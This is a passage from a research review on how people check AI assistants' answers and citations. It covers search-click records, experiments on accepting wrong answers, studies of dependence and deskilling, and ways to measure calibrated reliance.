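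The study is too small to establish that, and some of its figures are hard to explain. "I'm not sure" reduced acceptance by 7 points when the link was good and by 10 when it was bad. Sohn and colleagues treat this as a sign that doubt protects people mainly against bad links, but with 60 decisions in each condition, the difference is only two decisions. The totals also imply that people who didn't open the link accepted almost every answer when it led to an unrelated page but only about six in ten when it led to a supporting one, even though they should have had no way to tell the two apart.

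The study also measured whether people's decisions matched the linked source, rather than whether they were correct. Roughly half of the answers with unrelated links were right. If people accepted only 16 percent of such answers after checking, they must have rejected about two thirds of the right ones, or more. They had little choice, since they weren't allowed to search elsewhere. A hedge that sends readers to a bad citation can lead them to reject a right answer as easily as a wrong one, unless they can check other sources.

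## How people check answers in everyday use

People in experiments know that someone is studying how they judge answers. Records of ordinary browsing show that people open cited sources even less often when nobody has asked them to judge anything.

### What browsing records show

The best-known record comes from the Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed 900 American adults who had installed tracking software on their devices. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18 percent of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the Overview on only about 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without an Overview. They ended their browsing session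 on 26 percent of visits to pages with an Overview and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

The searches themselves could explain part of that gap, since Google tends to show Overviews for longer searches and those phrased as questions. But the differences remained after the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for each search's length and wording and for how readily each person clicked in general. For the shortest searches, the odds of clicking a result were about half as high with an Overview as without one, and the gap was smaller for longer searches. The link between Overviews and ending the session was much weaker for searches that began with a question word.

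Even with these controls, the study can't prove that Overviews cause people to click less, because Overviews were not randomly assigned. It also misses some clicks, because the researchers checked only whether the next page each person visited was one of the first three links cited in the Overview. Someone who expanded the list and opened the fifth source would not count, nor would someone who opened a search result first and a cited source afterwards. The researchers also collected the results pages again on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have changed. But even if they missed four of every five clicks, the true rate would be only 5 percent.

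In a later experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly assigned whether people saw Overviews. They had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks early in 2026. For some of them, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it clicked 0.38 outside links per search, excluding adverts, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. There were no such clicks on 72 percent of these searches when the Overview was visible and 54 percent when it was removed. The two groups behaved much the same on searches that triggered no Overview, so the Overviews almost certainly caused the difference.

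In a later summary with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen add that citations inside Overviews drew about 8 percent of all clicks. If that means clicks on pages with an Overview, the rate is about three clicks per hundred searches, more than in the Pew data but still very few.

The effect also depended on how comfortable people were with AI tools. When Overviews were visible, comfortable users clicked 0.14 fewer links per search than others. When the extension hid the Overviews, the two groups clicked about equally often. Since the comfortable users weren't simply people who seldom click, they seem to have accepted the summary instead of visiting a page.

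Hiding the Overviews did not measurably change how satisfied people were with Google or how they rated the quality of its information. Over 95 percent of people in both groups noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed a large change in how many websites its users visited.

People visit outside websites less often from ChatGPT than from Google. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, analysed the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was making web search available to more ChatGPT users. People visited an outside website from 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches. As far as the records show, nearly three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months.

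These figures only roughly indicate how often people check answers. Many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search, so there may be no source to open, and many people use Google to reach a site they already have in mind. The rate also varied with what people were doing. It was 13.6 percent when the household was mostly browsing sites for software developers around the same time, and 12.9 percent for academic research. It was among the lowest for reference sites, even though people might be expected to care about sources there.

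### Watching people use assistants

Browsing records don't show what people thought of an answer. In their study of nine assistants, published in April 2026, Ouyang and Narechania also watched 12 undergraduates use the assistants. They had first collected 1,517 references from the assistants' answers to 30 questions and graded them for how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective they were. ChatGPT and Claude did best, averaging 15.48 points out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan did worst, with 11.65.

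The researchers asked the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but did not mention the references. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25 percent for every assistant. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with rates of about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when it came from Alibaba's Qwen, whose references scored lowest for accuracy.

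Ouyang and Narechania call this a potential "trust gap", but they don't report how many of the answers were wrong. One question was why leaves change colour in the fall, and a student may already have known the answer. With 12 participants, the study is also too small to support firm comparisons between assistants.

The 21 people in Venkit and colleagues' study had more reason to check. They asked technical questions in their own fields, then questions on public debates, such as why zoos should exist. Each person thought aloud while using Google and one of three answer engines (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). The researchers encouraged them to open links.

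| Average number of sources | Hovered over | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| Answer engines | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Answer engines, question in line with the user's view | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Answer engines, question against the user's view | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The first two rows exaggerate the difference in diligence. The answer engines displayed only 4.3 sources on average, so users had fewer to look at. Google users also usually have to open a page to get an answer. One participant said of the citations, "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it." Others resented having to compare an answer with its sources, since they could have gone straight to the website.

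The last two rows are more revealing because they compare people using the same tools. People clicked more than three times as many sources when the question went against their own view. This fits Sperber and colleagues' idea that people are more wary of claims that clash with their beliefs. Nineteen of the 21 participants complained that the engines tended to take the side implied by the question. Outside a study, someone who likes zoos is more likely to ask why they should exist than why they shouldn't. She will then tend to get an answer that supports her view, the kind people check least.

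### What people say they do

People describe themselves as more careful than these records suggest. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified its responses some of the time, 14 said they always did, and 39 said they never did.

The survey and the browsing records can both be right, because "some of the time" could mean one answer in fifty or nearly all of them. If the 947 people in the middle each checked one answer in twenty, the 14 checked everything, and everyone asked the same number of questions, the whole group would check about 6 percent of its answers. Figures are much lower in surveys about regular checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly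 verified AI responses.

Some people probably also overestimate how often they check. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people in several countries who had seen AI answers in search results whether they clicked the links. A third said they always or often did, 37 percent said sometimes, and 28 percent said rarely or never. Even if that third clicked in only one search in ten, their clicks alone would produce an overall rate of over 3 percent, three times the rate in the Pew data.

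Survey figures can also understate how often chatbot users check sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports from the institute's 2026 survey that only 4 percent of people in 27 markets always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 percent for search engines. An article by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives 42 percent, but that is a share of chatbot users, while the 4 percent is a share of everyone surveyed. Since about 10 percent of people get news from chatbots in a given week, the two figures roughly agree, and the lower one mainly reflects how few people use chatbots for news.

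People also check answers in ways that a count of clicked citations misses. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, the most common methods were looking up more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people online had said. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. Many models' stated confidence matches their accuracy poorly, so people lose little by not asking about it. Comparing chatbots from different companies would be more useful, because they tend to cite different sites.

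If people often checked answers by searching again, their search histories should show it, but Agarwal and Sen found no clear sign of this. People who could see Overviews averaged 98 searches in two weeks, about five more than people who couldn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimate is too rough to rule out some extra checking, and Overviews may have prompted some searches while making others unnecessary. Shi and colleagues found that households searched Google, Bing and Yahoo more in the first few weeks after they began using ChatGPT regularly. Some of those searches may have been checks, or people may have been using both ChatGPT and search engines for a new project. Five to seven months later, their searches had fallen by about 39 percent of the earlier average.

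### What "85% confident" tells people to do

Few people ask a chatbot how confident it is, but in the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79 percent of respondents thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice, and 59 percent thought so for everyday questions such as recipes. A confidence display can help people decide when to check an answer only if they know what it means, but the people the researchers interviewed understood the same percentage in different ways.

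Some people read "85% confident" as the chance that the answer is right. That leaves a 15 percent risk of error, which is high enough to make checking worthwhile on most questions that matter. Others read it as proof that the system has already checked the answer, so they see no need to check it themselves. Still others take it as a sign of how far the sources agree, which could justify either checking or not checking, depending on whether the sources are independent of each other. The label would therefore lead some readers to check the sources and others not to, even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

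One interviewee said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", so it reassured him before he opened it. Another said she would probably not check a source if she was in a rush. Interviewees also differed widely in how many sources they wanted. One thought that at least ten good sources might be appropriate, while others were content with a single credible one. Several preferred designs that quoted the relevant passage, because they didn't have to search the page for it.

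### Why a missing click proves little

People who search and don't click on anything may still have found what they needed. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft watched recordings of complete search sessions and decided whether each search had succeeded. Of the 1,895 searches that ended without a click, they judged 53.2 percent successful. They judged 6.5 percent of the searches with a click unsuccessful. The sample contained extra sessions of the harder kinds, so these are not the rates for all searches. Because the judges inferred success from people's behaviour, they would probably have counted a search as successful if the user read a wrong answer, believed it and left.

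Many questions aren't worth checking. By the rule given earlier, someone who wants to know an actor's age should usually accept the answer. Some people say they do this deliberately. In a survey of 192 mostly German and Swiss adults by Ryser and colleagues, 11 percent of those who used language models said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One said that if it was acceptable to be wrong, "then I trust the information 100%", but that their trust fell to 70 or 80 percent when the answer had to be correct. Another relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but never for important questions in areas they knew nothing about. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9 percent said they double-checked when the subject was important or high-stakes.

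People can also learn something from a source without opening it. If the dog owner sees that the agriculture ministry is the source for the 21-day rule, she has some idea how far to trust it, and a preview may also show her the page's title. But she can't tell from the publisher's name whether the page contains the claim. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, GPT-5's weak point was whether the pages it cited contained its claims.

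People may open a source because they like the answer and want to read more, not because they are checking it. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses the use of Asta, a research assistant for scientists, and treats clicks on links as a sign of success. The average click rate was 5.5 percent on reports that a language model had graded as high quality and 3.8 percent on those graded as low quality, so people clicked more on the reports that needed less checking. This may not hold for other users, because scientists have more reason than most to follow up a good reference.

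To show that trust was misplaced, researchers would need to know which answers were wrong, whether people believed them, and what harm followed. The browsing records contain none of this. A low click rate does, however, limit how many errors readers can catch through the links. If one Overview in ten is wrong, in line with the accuracy estimate in the *New York Times*, and people open a cited source on one visit in a hundred, they could catch at most a tenth of the wrong answers this way, and only if every click landed on a wrong answer and revealed the error. They would have to catch the rest from the publisher's name, from what they already know, or by searching again.

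## Evidence that users come to depend on the assistant

Someone who rarely opens a source may be depending on the assistant, or may just be asking questions that aren't worth checking. Dependence can mean that users follow wrong answers now, check less as they get used to the assistant, or lose the ability or habit of judging sources without it. Each can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

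It is well established that users follow wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that people given real, relevant links still accepted two thirds of the wrong answers. The evidence that users check less over time is much thinner, and most of the evidence on lost ability comes from other tasks, such as arithmetic and colonoscopy. The studies that follow people over time or take the assistant away measure the effects of using AI in general, and none isolates the effect of citations or confidence displays.

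### A chatbot and a search engine together

Experimenters often give people either a chatbot or a search engine, but outside the lab people have both. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people both. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. For each question, the page showed a chatbot's answer with working links, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' memories.

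People differed sharply in how they checked. Eighty-two of them visited ordinary web pages on all six questions, while 63 never did. Only 13 percent neither wrote to the chatbot nor opened another page. The chatbot's links accounted for just 1 percent of the ordinary pages people visited, so those who checked mostly bypassed the citations. The search button probably encouraged this.

People still followed wrong answers. The researchers' statistical models estimated that a participant who was average on every measure chose the chatbot's answer about 75 percent of the time when it was right and 35 percent when it was wrong, though people varied widely. Every participant had access to a search engine, so the experiment can't show how much that access reduced reliance.

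People were about as likely to open a web page when an answer was wrong as when it was right. They were somewhat more likely to open one when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Trust in chatbots mattered far more, with the odds of opening an ordinary web page falling by over 90 percent for each standard deviation of extra trust. The figure is so large partly because most people either always checked or never did.

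Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people brought to the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who looked up the answers could have discovered that many were wrong and then reported less trust, so checking may have lowered trust, just as low trust may have led people to check. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that checking a chatbot is a routine largely separate from trust. The 82 people who looked up every question fit that description, but the strong link between checking and trust does not.

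The experiment also tested tone. Half of the participants saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" This warm style doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, raising the typical participant's probability of agreeing from about 35 to 53 percent. Only seven people mentioned the tone when they explained how they had decided what to trust.

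The warm style also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right answer, although this result just missed statistical significance. The style seems to have made people more agreeable in general, and there is little evidence that it specifically made them less able to resist errors. A friendly tone can still do harm, because it raises acceptance but is no indication of accuracy.

Visiting more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate, probably because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the wrong answer to each question. On the plant question, the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, and a Wikipedia list also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, the right answer. A person who found that page would have seen the same mistake in two sources.

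People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers suggest using such tools to check answers. But people were no more accurate on questions where they used those tools more than usual. The higher accuracy may therefore come from differences between the people who consult several tools and those who don't, rather than from using the tools. The sample may also be unusual, since most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

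### Do people check less as time passes?

Over the six questions, people did not become less likely to open web pages. They wrote to the chatbot less often, which Yazan and colleagues attribute to fatigue. But the session took only about 20 minutes on average, and a habit may take much longer to change.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) found that over three rounds of questions about videos, the share of participants who asked the AI without watching the relevant part rose by 15 percent for short videos and 17 percent for long ones. When the AI switched from helpful to deceptive answers, more participants asked it and then checked the video, with the share rising from 7.9 to 15.7 percent for short videos. Some evidently noticed that something was wrong, but most did not check the video in response.

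Longer-term studies rely on self-reports. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, a moderate change (0.39 of the standard deviation of individual changes). Over the same period, their positive and negative attitudes to AI both weakened. People can apparently come to feel more dependent on AI without becoming more enthusiastic about it, so a survey that measures only whether they like or trust the assistant could miss the change.

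*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. The share who used AI daily rose from 76.2 to 95.7 percent, while confidence in verifying answers to complex problems fell from 65.0 to 59.1 percent. The paper treats the fall as a sign of declining ability, but it could also mean that people had learned how hard such answers are to check. Neither of these longitudinal studies recorded how often people checked anything or varied what the AI displayed.

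*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand dependence on AI, quotes one participant who had stopped "doing [their] own research" to save time. Other participants had ChatGPT look into exercise or skincare routines. These accounts show that some people have handed over the work of finding and comparing sources, but they don't show how common this is or whether the same people read several good sources before they used AI.

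Surveys of critical thinking at work have a similar weakness. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues in which knowledge workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI, but describes such evidence as largely correlational. A survey of effort also can't show whether an employee judged the AI's sources less carefully or was only spared some tedious drafting.

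A trial published in November 2026 suggests that the habit of asking an AI can weaken. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Two weeks after the trial ended, the fourteen-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. About half of the participants shared usage records, which also showed less AI use in the fourteen-day group, but the differences were not statistically significant.

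The longer break also reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and did not significantly change how long people worked. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7 percent of those who abstained for two weeks mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would have asked an AI. Zhao and colleagues did not test how well anyone judged an answer or a source, so their trial is evidence about the habit of asking an AI but not about skill in judging what it says.

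### Judging news without the chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that comes closest to judging sources. Participants decided whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. The 67 people who completed the study took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot searched the web and argued for the right verdict.

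With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all the decline was on fake items, while people recognised real news about as well as before.

The larger fall in accuracy after people used the chatbot may reflect tiredness, or a tendency to coast once help has been available, rather than a loss of skill. At the start of each session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. If people had lost the skill, they should have done clearly worse at this point too. A real loss is still possible because the interval is so wide. The study also had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so people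 may simply have grown bored by the third session.

At a minimum, a month of practice with a persuasive fact-checking chatbot did not make people measurably better at the task. Yet 18 of the 67 participants were sceptical at first and came to believe the chatbot was teaching them. Language expressing agreement with the chatbot also rose from 20.9 to 28.5 percent. This is weaker evidence of dependence than it sounds, because the researchers had removed every news item that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so people were learning to agree with something that was nearly always right.

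### Fractions, reading and puzzles

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 participants. One group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other practised without it. In the two experiments on fractions, the researchers gave GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and both groups worked on three more problems alone.

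| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not weak participants who had copied GPT-5's answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (0.20 standard deviations). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading gap was larger, at 0.42 standard deviations.

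These experiments show that AI help can leave people worse at the next few problems than unaided practice does. They don't quite show that anyone lost a skill, because the unaided group had just had more practice. Participants took the test within minutes, so nobody knows whether the gap would last until the next day. They also had no financial reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on right answers.

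How people used GPT-5 seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as the group without AI. The two kinds of user had similar scores beforehand, but participants chose for themselves how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

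*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Here too, people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to, so the help itself may not explain the gap. None of these tasks involved weighing sources, and the researchers did not vary citations or confidence displays.

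### Doctors who stop using AI

Colonoscopy provides a longer test, on doctors doing their real jobs. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians' skills decline after they use AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

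That fall of 6 points would matter to patients, but the study compared two periods in which the patients or the season might also have differed. A Norwegian trial that deliberately withdrew the software, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, across 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had the software, while they used it and after it was withdrawn.

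| Patients with a polyp found | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After they stopped using it, their results did not differ significantly from their original results, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage. In this trial, the software had no measurable lasting effect on the doctors' skills.

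But the trial can't rule out a loss as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, too few to say much about them individually.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) suggests the opposite. This retrospective study of six doctors' later, independent work found better results among those who had trained with AI. With only six people, individual talent could explain the difference. All of this research concerns spotting things on a screen with software that cites no sources, so it is only indirect evidence of how people judge web pages.

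### Learning from a summary or from links

In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad describes experiments she ran with Jin Ho Yun to compare learning from AI summaries with learning from ordinary search results. The seven experiments had 10,462 participants, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). People who learned from summaries developed shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same.

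In one experiment, 1,501 people read advice that participants had written after researching with either AI or web search. Without knowing which tool each writer had used, they rated the AI users' advice as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, as reported in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so people with more at stake might behave differently.

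Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who follow links have to find the information and put it together themselves. If that is right, adding citations to a summary would help only readers who open them and do some of that work. But their main comparison was between summaries and links, so it can't show what citations add to a summary.

A Chinese experiment suggests that AI and web search work well together when people have to check their results. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 students to use AI, web search or both, and told all of them to verify what they found. Students with AI alone finished fastest and trusted their results most, but checked least. Those with both tools checked most and scored highest when they applied what they had learned to a similar task. Students kept their tools for that task,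 so the result doesn't show how well they would do without them. The instruction to verify may also account for much of the checking, since few people follow such a rule at home.

Reviews of AI in education are more favourable. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomised trials (955 students) of learning aids that run on language models. Students who used these aids scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on knowledge tests. But results varied so much across trials that the true effect in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88, and the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

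*The calculator analogy* describes four large reviews from 2025 that also found mostly positive effects. In one, the gains in knowledge and skills were larger and more robust than the gains in students' autonomy. A student can learn more anatomy from an AI tutor without getting better at deciding which medical website to believe, and tests of knowledge don't measure that ability.

Students' own impressions are a poor guide to how much they learn with an assistant. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more mentally engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods.

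### Designs that ask users to think first

Designers have tried to prevent dependence with cognitive forcing functions, such as having users commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. Ma and colleagues cite research in which these features reduced overreliance but made the task feel harder.

Committing to an answer first isn't enough to prevent overreliance. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered alone before seeing the AI's advice, yet those who saw the advice unmodified still followed more than half of the bad advice on logic questions. Rani and colleagues also asked participants to give a verdict and a confidence level before the chatbot replied, and their unaided judgment did not improve over the month. Neither experiment had a group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether committing first helped a little.

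An assistant can also ask questions instead of supplying the verdict. In the study by Rani and colleagues, more guiding questions in a conversation were associated with slightly lower accuracy on fake news while the chatbot was present, but higher accuracy afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). When the chatbot asked people how confident they were in their own judgment, their accuracy afterwards tended to be lower (a correlation of −0.42). This second result is not evidence against assistants displaying their own confidence, which the chatbot did not do.

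These correlations are a weak basis for a design. The researchers tested many conversational strategies, and the result for guiding questions barely reached statistical significance. Guiding questions were also more strongly linked to accuracy before the chatbot had spoken (0.46). This suggests people who were already good at spotting fakes were asked more of these questions, perhaps because they gave the chatbot more to ask about.

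The drawbacks of these features are easier to establish than the benefits. When Bo and colleagues withheld the advice's conclusion, people found the advice less helpful, and on one of the two tasks they took much longer without judging the advice any better. A company that judged these features by speed and satisfaction would drop them, and the evidence that they preserve users' skills is too weak to persuade it to keep them.

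### When dependence leaves people better informed

People who come to depend on an assistant may still end up knowing more, as philosophers who defend deference would expect. Rani and colleagues' results can be used to estimate when that happens. In week 4, their participants were 6.8 points less accurate without the chatbot than they had been at the outset. With it, they were 26.1 points more accurate than they were without it that week, which put them 19.3 points above their original level. Even if the loss was real, they would be better informed overall as long as they had the chatbot for enough of their judgments:

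break-even share = 6.8 ÷ (6.8 + 19.3) = 26 percent

Someone who always has a phone nearby would easily pass that mark. The Norwegian colonoscopies support this argument too. With the software on, the less experienced doctors found a polyp in about 8 more of every 100 patients. Those patients were better off whether or not their doctors could have done as well without the software, and a hospital can keep it running.

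The calculation depends on an assistant that is nearly always right, because the researchers removed the items their chatbot got wrong. The chatbot persuaded people to abandon their first judgment in 81 percent of the conversations where that judgment was mistaken. If an equally persuasive chatbot were wrong, it might talk many people out of correct judgments, and the 19-point gain would shrink or become a loss.

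Losing the ability to judge sources also matters more than losing the ability to do long division. Calculators almost never get long division wrong, but assistants do make mistakes, and users need some ability to judge sources to notice them. That ability becomes less useful as assistants become more accurate, but it is still worth having on subjects where nobody has tested the assistants.

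## How to measure calibration and dependence

When researchers compare two ways of showing sources, their choice of measure can change which one looks better. People may trust one display more but also accept more errors when they use it. And a test of how well people do with an assistant doesn't show whether they could still judge sources without it.

### Asking people how much they trust an assistant

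The easiest measure to use is a trust scale, a set of statements that people agree or disagree with. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used four statements with seven-point ratings, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy". People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the scale measured something consistent, but not necessarily what people would do.

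In one experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. About half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the advice. Trust averaged 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them. But people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct advice 29.6 percent of the time without highlights and 38.9 percent with them. That difference was only just statistically significant, but measuring trust alone would not have revealed it.

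Asking people how much they rely on an AI works somewhat better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, so it accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it.

Researchers can learn more from a survey by asking users for a number, such as how many of the assistant's next 100 answers will be right. If users say 90 and the true figure is 80, they overestimate it by 10 points. A trust rating of 4.4 has no true value to compare it with. But even users who correctly estimate 80 may not know which 20 answers are wrong, so researchers also need to record what people do with individual answers.

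### Counting the answers people accept

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of an assistant's answers that people accept. It is informative only when researchers report it separately for right and wrong answers. The experiment by Kim and colleagues on links and explanations shows how much can depend on the next step, which is combining the two rates into one score. If each question has two possible answers and the assistant is right a share *a* of the time, then:

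user accuracy = *a* × share of right answers accepted + (1 − *a*) × share of wrong answers rejected

The last two columns apply this formula to their acceptance rates, first for an assistant that is right half the time, as theirs was, and then for one that is right 95 percent of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Discrimination | User accuracy, assistant 50% right | User accuracy, assistant 95% right |
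|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Links alone do best when the assistant is right half the time. Adding an explanation does best when it is right 95 percent of the time, although people behave the same way in both columns. The ranking changes when the assistant is right about 57 percent of the time, as calculated earlier. A user who accepted every answer would score 95 percent with the better assistant and beat all three groups, even though she couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

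User accuracy is still worth reporting because people ask questions to get right answers. But when the assistant is good, accuracy mostly reflects how often users accept its answers, so it is a poor measure of their judgment. The 95 percent column is only an illustration, since people would probably treat a better assistant differently.

Other combined scores have similar problems. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without them, and the paper found no sign that explanations helped them tell correct advice from wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice, but less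 likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. An average of the two effects could have been near zero.

Bo and colleagues divide the share of good advice that people follow by the share of bad advice they follow. Someone who follows 10 percent of good advice and 2 percent of bad advice scores 5. Someone who follows 90 percent and 45 percent scores only 2, though she gets far more out of the assistant. If researchers publish both acceptance rates, readers can calculate whichever score they need.

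Many studies don't report both overreliance and underreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance as a separate measure and only 8 reported underreliance. A display that made people suspicious of everything would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance.

### Separating judgment from willingness to accept

Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other can understate the judgment of people who accept nearly everything, because their two rates have little room to differ. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, offers an alternative. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice with two measures:

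d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 98 percent about 2. The first measure, pronounced "d-prime", is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, with 0 meaning none. The second is the general tendency to accept or reject advice, with negative values meaning a tendency to accept.

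Suppose one user accepts 60 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, while another accepts 98 and 90 percent. The first, more cautious user is the better judge if we subtract the two rates (20 points against 8), but the second is better if we use d′ (0.77 against 0.51). The d′ formula assumes that right and wrong answers vary equally in how convincing they seem. If they don't, d′ may overstate how well the second user tells right answers from wrong ones.

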